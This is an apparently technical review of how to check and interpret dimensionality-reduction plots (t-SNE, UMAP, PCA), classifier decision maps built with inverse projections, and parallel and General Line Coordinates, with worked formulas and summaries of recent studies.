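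Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher in the two-dimensional map than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances across so many genes are too noisy to be worth preserving, while Bergam and colleagues would call it exaggeration. The shift of squared distances explains why both readings are possible, and choosing between them takes evidence from outside the map. Lause and colleagues supply some of that evidence by simulating cells with known types, because the types in the published data came from clustering. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This answers the worry that the labels were circular, but it doesn't test whether the methods create false clusters, because the simulated types were real. A fair test of that would use cells with no types.

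Chari and Pachter conclude that such maps do more harm than good even for exploring data, and prefer separate plots, each designed to answer one question. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, such as whether two clusters are distinct, provided that someone then tests each hypothesis on the full data. Neither group would compute anything from the coordinates of the dots. On the evidence here, Lause and colleagues are right that a map can be useful for forming guesses about groups, as long as its reader doesn't take the gaps between groups as measured distances and uses distortion scores to find which neighbourhoods the projection failed to preserve.

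## Checking a particular projection

A reader can't tell from the dots alone which groups and gaps in a projection exist in the data. Anyone with the original table can find out by using a computer to compare every distance in it with the corresponding distance in the plot. The first step is to write down the claim the plot has to support, for example "these two kinds of honey differ" or "this patient resembles those three". The claim determines which score to compute, since a plot can preserve neighbours but distort distances. The next steps are to compute that score, run the projection again several times, and mark the dots that fail either check.

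### What scientists claim from their plots

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how people outside computer science use projections. They counted citations of 78 projection methods in 21,249 papers from 20 subject areas, then closely read 71 papers, 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. In their text, 46 of the 71 papers compared several clusters, 34 gave a meaning to axes or regions of the plot, and 29 related the positions of the dots to another variable. Only 9 discussed a single dot and 5 discussed outliers. Most claims were therefore about groups and the space between them, which t-SNE and UMAP can badly misrepresent.

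Scientists most often used projections to confirm that their measurements could tell known groups apart. They coloured the dots by a known property and checked whether the colours separated. Cashman and colleagues describe this as using the projection as "an ad-hoc statistical test". In one of their examples, physicists measured 41 honey samples with an "electronic tongue", a device that takes electrical readings, and plotted the readings with PCA. The dots separated by flower, and the physicists took this as confirmation that the device could identify where the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues object that a projection loses information, and suggest training a classifier on all the attributes instead.

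The objection is weaker for PCA than for t-SNE or UMAP. If a straight line separates two groups on a PCA plot, extending that line at right angles to the page separates them in the full data too, so the honey samples were separable. But overlap on a PCA plot doesn't show that groups are inseparable in the full data. In another of the 71 papers, chemists could not distinguish three species of turmeric plant with PCA, but did so with a method that uses the species labels. That success is not conclusive either, because a method that searches for separating directions will often find some in a small sample with many attributes. In both cases, the convincing test is whether a classifier can identify new samples.

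Cashman and colleagues also found papers in which researchers interpreted the distances between t-SNE clusters, treated the four quadrants of a plot as four clusters, or ran t-tests on PCA coordinates. They give examples of these errors but no counts, so the study doesn't show how common they are. Their criticism of the t-tests is too broad. The test is circular if the groups came from clustering the same data. But if the groups were known beforehand, as with the flowers, PCA didn't use them, and a test on a coordinate chosen in advance is sound.

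### Stress, for claims about distance

Stress is the usual score for a claim such as "type A is twice as far from B as from C". As before, d(i,j) is the distance between cases i and j in the data, and g(i,j) is the gap between their dots. The most common version, normalized stress, is

√( Σ (d(i,j) − g(i,j))² / Σ d(i,j)² )

where both sums run over all pairs. A score of 0 means that every gap equals the distance it represents. Pairs drawn too close together and pairs drawn too far apart both raise the score, so stress alone doesn't show which error occurred.

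Because the formula subtracts distances on the page from distances in the data, stress depends on the plot's size. Suppose three cases lie at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another. A right-angled triangle with sides of those lengths reproduces the distances exactly, so its stress is 0. Doubling the triangle's size raises the stress to √(50/50) = 1, and tripling it raises the stress to 2. Placing all three dots on one spot also gives a stress of 1, so the tripled triangle scores worse than a single dot, even though it keeps the distances in proportion.

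Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, used more than 20 data sets to test how much a plot's size affects comparisons based on normalized stress. They compared t-SNE, dots placed at random in a small square, and multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that arranges dots to keep stress low. MDS should preserve distances best and the random dots worst, but normalized stress gave this order in only 4.2% of cases. In 83.3%, it ranked the random dots ahead of t-SNE, probably because t-SNE draws large maps. Stress has no upper limit for a plot that is too large, while a plot that is far too small scores about 1 whatever it shows. When they enlarged every plot tenfold, the random dots scored better than both methods in 79.2% of cases.

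Their remedy is to resize each plot by whatever factor makes its stress smallest before comparing scores. That factor is

Σ d(i,j)·g(i,j) / Σ g(i,j)²

For the triangle at double size, the scaling factor is 100/200 = ½, which restores the perfect drawing. (The paper's printed formula has Σ d(i,j)² in the denominator, which would give 2 and double the triangle again. The paper's corrected scores rank the methods the same way at both sizes, so the code presumably uses the right factor.) With this correction, the expected order appeared in 90.8% of cases. The Shepard goodness score, which checks only whether longer distances in the data get longer gaps on the page, did about as well without any resizing.

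The correction also changes published rankings. Smelser and colleagues rescored plots of 17 data sets from a survey by Espadoto and colleagues. t-SNE ranked last of five methods on 12 of them under normalized stress, but second on 12 under the corrected score.

Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* that KL divergence, the mismatch that t-SNE minimises, also depends on a plot's size, which is a flaw when people use it to compare plots. They added more and more noise to plots and resized each one at random. As the plots got worse, normalized stress sometimes improved, while the scores that ignore size steadily worsened.

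### Trustworthiness and continuity, for claims about neighbours

A claim that certain cases are alike needs a score for neighbourhoods. Choose a number of neighbours k, and let n be the number of cases. Let r(i,j) be the rank of case j among the neighbours of case i in the data, so that the nearest has rank 1. The set Uₖ(i) contains the false neighbours of i, which are among its k nearest on the page but not in the data. Trustworthiness is

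1 − 2 / (n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

where the inner sum runs over the cases j in Uₖ(i). Continuity has the same form. It sums over the missing neighbours, which are among the k nearest in the data but not on the page, and uses their ranks on the page in place of r(i,j).

With six cases and k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2/(6·1·8) = 1/24. Suppose five cases have the right nearest neighbour in the plot, but the dot nearest to the sixth represents its fourth-nearest case. The sum is 4 − 1 = 3, so trustworthiness falls from 1 to 1 − 3/24 = 0.875. If the sixth case's true nearest neighbour is second nearest in the plot, continuity falls only to 1 − 1/24, or about 0.958.

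Every false neighbour takes the place of a missing one, so the two errors are always equally frequent. The scores differ in how heavily they weigh these errors. Squashing a globe flat puts places from opposite sides on top of each other, which mainly lowers trustworthiness. Cutting it open along the Pacific puts Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges of the map, which mainly lowers continuity. Trustworthiness matters more for a claim that two cases are alike because their dots are close, while continuity matters more for a claim that two cases are unlike because their dots are far apart.

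A trustworthiness score of 0.6 is poor, because random neighbours give about 0.5, according to Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003) in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*. The formula also assumes that k is less than half the number of cases. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic*, a paper on bacterial communities, gives the formula but sets k to about 75% of the number of cases. This makes the factor 2n − 3k − 1 negative, so errors would push the score above 1.

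A high trustworthiness score may hide many errors. Suppose that a plot of 1,000 cases replaces all ten nearest neighbours of every case with the ten next nearest. The penalties for each case run from 1 to 10 and add up to 55, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2·55/(10·1,969), or about 0.994, even though the plot has lost all ten neighbours of every case. Such a plot may be acceptable for a claim about broad groups, but it is useless for a claim about which patient is most like another. The share of nearest neighbours that the plot keeps is worth reporting too.

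Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, deliberately made misleading plots that keep high scores. Slides by Telea (2025) include an example for measurements of human activity. The original t-SNE plot had a trustworthiness and a continuity of 0.99, and the misleading one had 0.98 and 0.97. The overlap between each case's neighbours in the data and in the plot fell much further, from 0.37 to 0.13. A high score is therefore not enough to accept a plot, although a low one is a good reason to reject it. Because scores that rise and fall together add little as separate checks, Telea recommends grouping them and using one from each group.

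### Checking clusters before the dots are drawn

Stress and trustworthiness don't use labels, so they can't show why an expected cluster is missing from a plot. The silhouette score uses labels, but when computed on the plot it measures only how separate the groups look. When computed on the original data, it can be low even if t-SNE correctly groups similar cases.

Both t-SNE and UMAP place their dots to fit weighted links between neighbours (in t-SNE, the shares of similarity). In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) score only the links, before any dots are placed. The precision of a case is the total weight of its links to cases with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links. If its links to cases with the same label weigh 1.2 in total and its other links weigh 0.3, its precision is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

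Recall measures whether the links hold a group together:

recall = T / (T + α·F + (1 − α)·F′)

T is the number of cases with the same label that have a direct link to the case, and F is the number that don't. F′ is the number that aren't connected to the case even through a chain of links within the group. The user sets α between 0 and 1, depending on how dense a cluster should be. Suppose a case has direct links to two of the four others in its group, and the remaining two are linked only to each other. Its recall is 2/4 at any α. Linking the case to one of those two raises its recall to 3/4 at α = 1 and to 1 at α = 0, because a chain now connects it to the last case.

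Van der Hoorn and colleagues first tried this on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, using t-SNE at different perplexities (roughly, the number of neighbours it considers). At a perplexity of 2, precision was 1 but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many fragments. At 5, chains of links connected all the points within each cluster. By 68, every point was linked directly to all the others in its cluster, and there were still no links between clusters. Links between clusters reduced precision to 0.92 at 80 and to 0.37 at 149.

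In another test, they found that a UMAP plot of brain fibres had wrongly split one class into two pieces, with another class between them. The split class had very high recall, so the links did connect it, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. The split came from the placement of the dots. The second plot had a higher silhouette score, but that score could not have shown whether the split in the first plot was real.

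Van der Hoorn and colleagues also examined 735 recordings of human activity with 561 attributes and six labels. At UMAP's default setting, 97% of one class's link weight was within that class. Two other classes shared many links with each other, as did the remaining three. This suggests three clusters, although there are six labels. Precision rose considerably when they replaced the labels with three clusters found by another method. This is weak evidence for three clusters, because merging groups can never lower precision, and a single label for everything would give a precision of 1.

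High precision and recall don't show that clusters are far apart. An "impostor" dataset with hardly any clusters has the same t-SNE links as the strongly clustered data it imitates, so both would get identical scores. Supporting a claim about how distinct two groups are still requires the distances in the original data.

### Running the projection again

UMAP and t-SNE usually involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different plots. Many programs let the user fix the random seed, which makes a plot reproducible but hides this variation. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. Before comparing runs, they lined up the plots using Procrustes alignment, so that a mere rotation wouldn't count as a change.

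The plots hardly changed between runs on some data sets but varied a lot on others. For one artificial data set made of circles, even the number of visible clusters differed between runs with the same settings. The researchers suggest showing the median position of each dot across all runs. These median plots did about as well as single runs on most quality scores.

A pattern can appear in every run without being real. Nylund and colleagues also gave UMAP points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which is a single round cloud with no clusters. The plots were almost identical in every run, and they all showed dense and sparse patches that do not exist in the distribution. UMAP had fitted the random unevenness of that particular sample, so each run on the same sample repeated the mistake.

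To detect this, they change the data slightly before each run, either by adding noise or by leaving out some cases. Noise of 1% or 5% of the standard deviation reduced the false patches with little effect on the quality scores. More noise generally made the plots worse at showing neighbours but better on several scores for clusters and overall distances, so the right amount again depends on the claim. Another check is to simulate a single Gaussian cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data and project it with the same settings. If the simulated cloud shows similar clusters, the clusters in the real plot are not evidence of types.

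### Marking the unreliable parts

A plot can score well overall and still have a bad region. Trustworthiness is a sum over cases, so colouring each dot by its share of the penalty shows where the false neighbours are. In an early version of this idea, Kaski and colleagues discarded the least trustworthy genes from plots of yeast data, and the trustworthiness of the rest improved. Marking such dots is safer than deleting them, because deletion raises the score without placing any remaining dot more accurately, and the deleted cases may be the ones that matter.

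Nylund and colleagues tried five ways to show how much the dots move between runs:

- the median plot, with each dot coloured by how far it moves
- a row of plots that range from typical to unusual runs
- an ellipse around each dot that covers most of its positions
- lines that trace each dot from one run to the next
- a density map of all runs together

The coloured median plot is the easiest to read, but it doesn't show where a dot moves, so a case that switches between two clusters still appears in one place. The row of plots shows changes in the clusters but makes single dots hard to follow. The researchers did not test any of these displays with readers, so these advantages are only their own impressions so far. Movement and false neighbours also need separate marks, because a dot may land among the same wrong neighbours every time.

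### Choosing settings until the plot looks right

All these checks lose their value if someone keeps changing the settings until the plot passes. Suppose a false split between two groups appears by luck in one in 20 plots. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because similar settings give similar plots. But a reader who sees only the chosen plot can't know how many others there were. Cashman and colleagues found that papers omitted settings such as the perplexity of t-SNE. Most had probably used the defaults, but the omission could hide cherry-picking.

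Normalized stress depends on the size of the plot. Smelser and colleagues could produce all six possible rankings of MDS, t-SNE and random dots on a data set of iris flowers just by choosing the sizes of the plots.

Labels make the problem harder to notice. Van der Hoorn and colleagues combined precision and recall to choose the perplexity for 19,029 brain fibres in eight classes. The default of 30 had broken the classes into pieces, and they arrived at 606. One class still held together poorly. That class alone needed 1,331, or 4,609 for a denser cluster, but at 4,609 three other classes were no longer clearly separated. This search is a reasonable way to find out what the links can show, but if someone chooses the perplexity to make the classes appear, their appearance doesn't confirm that the classes are natural groups. Van der Hoorn and colleagues advise against tuning the links to fit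 an expected structure because this can impose clusters on the data, though their own search comes close to such tuning.

Scores computed without labels can also favour the wrong settings. Real measurements contain noise, and a plot that preserves neighbours in noisy data partly reproduces the noise. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* therefore argues for comparing a plot with the underlying signal instead of the noisy measurements. This is straightforward in a simulation, where the signal is known, but with real data an analyst must first estimate the signal.

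A simple safeguard is to randomly split the cases in half before drawing anything. The analyst can try any settings on the first half, then writes down the claim, the chosen settings and the score that would count against the claim. The analyst then projects the second half with those settings, either once or in a set number of runs decided in advance, and reports the result whether or not the pattern reappears.

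## Drawing a classifier's decisions as a map

A projection shows only the cases in a table, but people who rely on a classifier also want to know how it would classify new cases. A decision map colours every pixel of the plot, including the space between the dots, by the class the model assigns there. Each colour is the model's actual output for a particular input, but a flat image can show very few of the possible inputs, and the drawing method determines which ones.

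### From a pixel to an input

A pixel is only a position on a page, whereas a classifier needs a value for every attribute. A decision map therefore needs an inverse projection, a function that turns a position on the plane into a full set of attribute values. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, give a recipe in seven steps:

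1. Train the classifier f.
2. Choose a projection P and learn an inverse projection P⁻¹ from the data.
3. Project the cases to get a scatter plot.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the plot.
5. Send each pixel p back to the data space, which gives the input P⁻¹(p).
6. Run the classifier on that input.
7. Colour the pixel by the answer, f(P⁻¹(p)).

If the cases are small images of handwritten digits, step 5 turns each pixel of the map into 784 grey values, which form a new image. If the classifier labels this image a 7, the pixel gets the colour for 7.

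Most comparisons include DBM, SDBM and DeepView. DBM goes back to *Image-Based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* (Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, 2019). It works with any projection and usually trains a neural network as the inverse. SDBM trains one network for both the projection and its inverse. DeepView places the dots using a version of UMAP that takes the classifier's outputs into account.

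None of these inverses is exact. If two different cases land on the same spot, the inverse can return only one input for it. The pixel under a dot may therefore show a different class from the one the model gives the case itself, so it is safer to colour the dots by the model's output for the real cases. The reason for drawing a map is to show the model's decisions in the empty areas, where there is no known case to compare the result with.

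### How little fits on a page

If we divide each of ten attributes into ten levels, we split the data space into ten billion cells. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels shows the classifier's decisions for a million inputs, one per pixel, so it covers at most a million cells, or 0.01% of the total. With 20 attributes, the share falls to a millionth of a millionth of one per cent.

Adding pixels hardly helps if the inverse projection is smooth, because most of the new inputs fall into cells that the map already touches. For example, an inverse projection might send all pixels to a flat plane in the data space. The nine borders between the levels of one attribute cut this plane along nine parallel lines, so ten attributes give 90 lines. There are 45 pairs of attributes, so the lines cross at most 45·9·9 = 3,645 times and divide the plane into at most 1 + 90 + 3,645 = 3,736 pieces. Each piece lies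 in a single cell, so the map touches at most 3,736 of the ten billion cells at any resolution, though a curved surface can touch more.

These percentages make the loss look somewhat worse than it is. Most cells contain combinations of values that no real case would have, and a table of 5,000 cases can't occupy more than 5,000 cells. The map only needs to pass through the parts of the space where the model will make decisions.

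### Measuring what the maps show

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, started with data they could view directly, 100 iris flowers of two species with three attributes each. They trained six classifiers, coloured the three-dimensional space by each classifier's decisions, and plotted the inputs that each map's pixels represent in the same space. With all three mapping methods, these inputs formed a surface that ran through or near the flowers. The boundary on the map is the curve where this surface cuts the classifier's real boundary.

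With more attributes, nobody can see the surface, so they estimated its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which points spread out locally. A bent sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room still has an intrinsic dimension of 2. For each point, they ran PCA on its 120 nearest neighbours and counted the directions needed to cover 95% of the spread. If the directions account for 60%, 37%, 2% and 1%, the count is 2.

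They used five data sets of 5,000 cases each. Three were artificial, made of ten round clusters, and the other two were smartphone recordings of human activity and images of handwritten digits. The table gives the average intrinsic dimension of the cases before and after they were mapped to the plane and back.

| Data set | Attributes | Original cases | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
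| Clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Human activity | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| Digits | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

They then repeated the measurement for the inputs behind maps of 500 by 500 pixels. For DBM and SDBM, the result was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged about 2.2, with values up to 9 near the cases. When they redrew two of these areas with many more pixels, the values fell to nearly 2, because DeepView's surface is crumpled and looks like a flat sheet only in small enough pieces.

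The estimates are rough, because 120 neighbours are probably too few to show that the 100-attribute clusters spread in 100 directions. But this error makes the gap between data and map look smaller than it is, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion. The study has only two real data sets, though the result hardly depends on the data.

DBM, SDBM and DeepView use smooth or piecewise smooth functions, which cannot turn a plane into anything of higher dimension, so the surfaces were to be expected. The measurements are more useful for showing how crumpled each surface is. Wang and Telea point out that a plane does not always turn into a surface, because Peano described a continuous curve in 1890 that passes through every point of a square, and similar constructions could in principle fill a space of many dimensions. Even a space-filling map would not remove the limit, because a million pixels still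 give only a million inputs.

### Different maps of the same model

Each mapping method cuts through the same decision boundaries along a different surface. Espadoto, Rodrigues and Telea (2019), in *Visual Analytics of Multidimensional Projections for Constructing Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, noted that the picture depends on the projection as well as the classifier. Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, showed how much the inverse projection affects the picture. They added three more inverse projections: iLAMP, which works from nearby known cases; RBF, its smoother successor; and iMDS, which calculates attribute values from distances.

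Some of the maps made simple models look complicated. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but the DeepView and iLAMP maps of the iris data showed it as jagged and broke the classes into separate patches. The effect is similar to crumpling a sheet of paper, dipping the ball halfway into ink and smoothing it out. The surface of the ink is flat, but the stain on the paper has ragged edges and islands. Of the six maps, only the one made with iMDS captured the straight boundary well, because its surface is nearly flat.

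The usual quality score for an inverse projection is its reconstruction error, the average squared distance between a known case and the input that comes back from its dot. iLAMP and RBF have an error of zero by design, since their surfaces pass through every known case. This is no evidence about the gaps between cases, where iLAMP's surface has sharp creases and breaks. For the handwritten digits, DBM, SDBM and DeepView had errors below 0.06, while iMDS had an error of about 619,000 and returned images of pure noise. Those noisy images had an intrinsic dimension of 28.68, compared with 20.04 for the real digits, so a high dimension is not a sign of quality in itself. (The 2025 study counted every direction with at least 1% of the spread, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

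Wang and Telea found a trade-off between smoothness and precision. Smooth surfaces miss some cases, and surfaces that follow the cases closely tend to be crumpled. They prefer the smoother methods, DBM, SDBM and RBF, because their maps are easier to interpret. This is reasonable if the classifier has smooth boundaries, but they judged the maps by how smooth they looked, and a smooth map of a classifier with ragged boundaries would also be misleading.

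DBM, SDBM and RBF also have an advantage over DeepView for comparing two classifiers, because their surfaces don't change with the classifier as DeepView's does. If the projection and inverse projection stay fixed, any difference between two maps made with one of these methods comes from the models.

### Marking the pixels to distrust

An analyst can compute measures for every pixel and show them next to the map or as shading on top of it. Wang, Machado and Telea's measures include the distance to the nearest data, the distance to the decision boundary and the gradient.

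The distance to the nearest data is the distance, across all the attributes, between the input behind a pixel and the closest real case. It should be small near the dots and grow away from them. Where it is large, the colour shows how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike anything in the table. Fading out these pixels is a simple precaution, though someone has to choose the cut-off. The measure will be less useful in data with many noisy attributes, because all distances there are similar.

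The gradient measures how far the input moves when the pixel moves by one step. Let h be the distance in the data space between the inputs of a pixel's left and right neighbours, and v the same distance for the neighbours above and below. The gradient is

√( (h/2)² + (v/2)² )

If h = 6 and v = 8, the gradient is 5. A high gradient means that the map skips part of the data space between adjacent pixels, so it doesn't show what the model does there. In the 2025 study, the gradients of the DBM and SDBM maps were high along the decision boundaries. The maps therefore omit the most in the areas readers examine most closely, and a boundary that looks sharp may represent a wide gap in the data space.

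Of the three, only the distance to the decision boundary can show what the model does away from the surface. Suppose a model with three attributes assigns class 1 if x₃ > 0.1 and class 2 otherwise, and all the map's inputs have x₃ = 0. The whole map has one colour, which makes the model look stable, although raising x₃ by slightly more than 0.1 changes the class of any input on it. To detect this, the analyst must search for the smallest change in any attribute that flips the class, which takes much longer than colouring a pixel. The iris maps didn't have this problem because their surfaces cut the boundaries roughly at right angles.

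These measures show which pixels to distrust, but they don't add inputs to the map. Using the same projection and inverse projection to map a simple classifier with a known boundary also helps. If a straight boundary comes out jagged, the same jags in the map of the real model probably come from the drawing method.

### Calculating the input from distances

A neural network used as an inverse projection is itself a black box, so a reader cannot easily tell why a pixel stands for one input and not another. *MultiInv* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends iMDS and replaces the network with multilateration, a geometric method that finds an unknown position from its distances to known ones.

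In two dimensions, three reference points are enough. Suppose a point (a, b) has squared distances of 5, 13 and 5 to the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4):

a² + b² = 5

(a − 4)² + b² = 13

a² + (b − 4)² = 5

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves −8a + 16 = 8, so a = 1. Subtracting it from the third leaves −8b + 16 = 0, so b = 2.

For n attributes, the method needs n + 1 reference cases. It measures the distance on the page from the pixel to each case's dot and assumes that the distance in the data space is the same. This gives n + 1 equations, and subtracting the first from the others again leaves n linear equations for the n attribute values.

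This also shows what shape the map must have. Let q be the pixel's position, yᵢ the dot of reference case i, and dᵢ the distance between them. The linear equations contain these distances only in the form

dᵢ² − d₁² = ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖y₁‖² − 2(yᵢ − y₁)·q

The squared term in q has cancelled, so with a fixed set of reference cases, the attribute values change linearly with the pixel's position and the map is a flat slice through the data space. Blumberg and colleagues tried nearly this method, choosing the reference cases whose distances the projection had preserved best. On one data set, their map was perfectly smooth but put most of the dots in the wrong class.

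Each random draw of reference cases gives a different slice, which explains why Wang and Telea found that iMDS produces a plane blurred by noise. Drawing many times and keeping the most central of the resulting inputs worked better.

MultiInv relies heavily on distances on the page matching those in the data. When Blumberg and colleagues held back 20% of the iris cases and used MDS as the projection, its reconstruction error was about 0.004, much like that of three rival methods. On bank-customer data with 63 attributes, its error was between 7 and 10, while the rivals' errors stayed below 0.07. In another test, the data formed two interlocking rings in three dimensions, which always seem to cross when drawn flat, and the map was wrong near the false crossing. MultiInv is therefore best suited to data that are nearly flat already. It does not suit t-SNE or UMAP, and it needs more cases than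 attributes.

### Moving the surface through the data

MultiInv makes the slice easier to understand but still shows only one slice. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the slice. One network summarises in 16 numbers, called z, what the projection has lost about each case. A second network rebuilds the case from its position on the page and z. A third network is trained to predict the position from z alone, and training penalises the first network when that prediction is accurate, so that z contains mainly the lost information. For an empty pixel, the method interpolates z from the known cases.

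The user picks a source position s on the map and a real case as the target. Let Δz be the target's z minus the source's. For every pixel p, the method replaces z with

z + α · exp(−‖p − s‖² / 2σ²) · Δz

The user controls α with a slider. At α = 0 the surface is in its original place, positive values pull it towards the target, and negative values push it away. The width σ determines how much of the source's surroundings moves with it. At a distance of σ from the source, the shift is about 61% of its full size.

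In a demonstration with three attributes and six classes, the researchers pulled the surface with α = 0.9 and pushed it with α = −0.8. The decision map changed each time as the surface reached parts of the space that the original map had missed. On larger data sets, they moved the surface through 50 settings of α. The combined inputs from all 50 settings had an intrinsic dimension of about 3, compared with about 2 for a fixed surface. One target therefore adds about one dimension, and the researchers expect several targets to add correspondingly more. Covering ten dimensions this way would take eight targets. With ten slider settings for each, that makes 100 million maps, so users must decide where to look. They may also stop at a map that makes the model look better than it is, so a published map should come with its source, target, α and σ.

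There is some evidence that the inputs LCIP generates look realistic. On clothing images, iLAMP and RBF sometimes blended high heels with boots, so the colour of such a pixel only shows how the model treats a shoe that doesn't exist. LCIP returned recognisable items. In a separate test, 15 people correctly sorted real and generated animal faces only 39.67% of the time. The generated faces came from a separate image generator that LCIP steers, which must account for part of the realism. The study tested image editing and didn't show that a movable map helps readers understand a classifier better. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the controls are less intuitive when the data aren't images.

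### Questions that a map can settle

A decision map can show that a model does something, but not that it never does it. If two models' maps differ at a pixel, the models give different answers to that input, but models whose maps match everywhere may still disagree on inputs the maps leave out. If a map contains an input that resembles a known case but belongs to another class, the boundary is no farther from the case than that input is, though it may be much closer in a direction the map leaves out. The area of a colour doesn't measure how many inputs belong to the class, because the inverse projection stretches some parts of the page and compresses others.

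It is harder to tell whether two regions of the same class are connected. Two separate patches on a map may belong to one region, just as a flat cross-section of a horseshoe can show two separate pieces of metal. If the inverse projection is continuous and the pixels are fine enough not to skip over a gap, all the inputs in a single patch lie in the same region, but the class may have other regions that the map doesn't show. In the iris data, one of the decision tree's two classes consisted of two separate regions. In 2024, the DBM map showed both regions, but the SDBM and DeepView maps did not. In 2025, when DBM used a different projection, none of the six maps showed two regions.

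An analyst can test whether two cases lie in the same region by searching the full data space for a path between them along which the model's answer never changes. Finding such a path proves that the cases are connected, but a failed search is only weak evidence that they are not. A decision tree doesn't require this search, because its rules divide the space into boxes and a program can check exactly which boxes of the same class touch.

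The directions on a map are foreign terms, like the axes of a projection. But each pixel corresponds to a full set of attribute values, and a program can display them when the reader points at the pixel, or colour the map by one attribute at a time. Wang reports in his thesis, *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (2025), that decision maps helped geologists interpret a model that classifies mineral deposits by their origin. A geologist can judge whether a pixel's values could occur in a real deposit, which is worth checking before interpreting the pixel's colour.

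## Drawing every attribute: occlusion and clutter

Projections and decision maps draw each case as a single point, and a reader can't recover all its attributes from that point. An alternative is to give every attribute its own axis and draw each case as a line that passes through all the axes. This loses no information about a single case, but when there are several hundred, the lines cover and cross one another, and the values are hard to read even though they are all drawn.

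### Parallel coordinates

In parallel coordinates, each attribute has its own vertical axis, and the axes stand side by side. Each case is drawn as a series of connected straight segments that meets every axis at the case's value for that attribute. Statisticians drew rankings this way in the nineteenth century, and Alfred Inselberg worked out the geometry starting in 1977.

The segments between two neighbouring axes show how those two attributes are related. Suppose the axes are 1 apart and x₂ = m·x₁ + b for every case. At a distance t to the right of the first axis, the segment of a case has the height

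(1 − t)·x₁ + t·(m·x₁ + b) = x₁·(1 − t + t·m) + t·b

The bracket is zero at t = 1/(1 − m), so the height there does not depend on x₁, and all the segments, or their extensions, pass through one point. If x₂ = 10 − x₁, the segments meet halfway between the axes at height 5. If x₂ = 2·x₁, their extensions meet to the left of the first axis, so the reader sees a fan with no crossings. If m = 1, the segments are parallel. As a rule of thumb, crossing segments mean that one attribute falls as the other rises.

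This works only for neighbouring axes. Nine attributes form 36 pairs, but one plot puts only 8 of those pairs side by side, so showing every pair takes at least five plots with different axis orders.

### General Line Coordinates

Kovalerchuk generalised parallel coordinates, and star-shaped plots whose axes radiate from a centre, into a family called General Line Coordinates (GLC). The axes may be curved, tilted, disconnected or overlapping, but each case in the data is still drawn as a connected graph. There are infinitely many such plots, which is useful, according to *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023), because different data sets may need different plots before a pattern becomes visible.

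Shifted Paired Coordinates, one member of the family, split the attributes into pairs and give each pair a small scatter plot, with the plots side by side. The case (3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6) becomes a dot at (3, 2) in the first plot, (1, 4) in the second and (2, 6) in the third. Arrows link the dots in that order. A reader can recover all six values from the dots' coordinates. If the pairs are instead attributes 2 and 1, 3 and 6, and 5 and 4, the same case has dots at (2, 3), (1, 6) and (2, 4), and the path looks quite different.

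*Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making* (2022) points out that such a plot needs an even number of attributes. If the number is odd, someone has to repeat, drop or construct an attribute.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues list several theorems about the family. According to one, different cases always get different directed graphs if no two axes overlap. According to another, half as many dots are enough if the two axes of each pair do not lie along the same line. According to a third, parallel coordinates and Shifted Paired Coordinates preserve distances. For example, (3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6) and (4, 2, 1, 7, 2, 2) differ by 1, 3 and 4 in three attributes, so their squared distance is 1 + 9 + 16 = 26. In the drawing, the gaps between matching dots are also 1, 3 and 4. This doesn't contradict the limit on projections, because that limit applies to drawings with one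 dot per case. But the reader has to square and add the gaps, which few people can do by eye even for three dots.

### One case can be read back, but a set may not

The theorems that prove a drawing is lossless are about single cases. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets (2017), in *Constructing Interactive Visual Classification, Clustering and Dimension Reduction Models for n-D Data*, also define "lossless" by whether someone can restore the points from their graphs. But a plot of a data set puts many graphs on one page, and the theorems don't guarantee that a reader can separate them.

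Two cases with three attributes are enough to show the problem. In parallel coordinates, (1, 5, 1) and (9, 5, 9) give segments from 1 to 5 and from 9 to 5 in the first gap, and from 5 to 1 and from 5 to 9 in the second. The cases (1, 5, 9) and (9, 5, 1) give the same four segments. A reader therefore can't tell from the plot whether the first and third attributes rise together, as in the first data set, or one falls as the other rises, as in the second.

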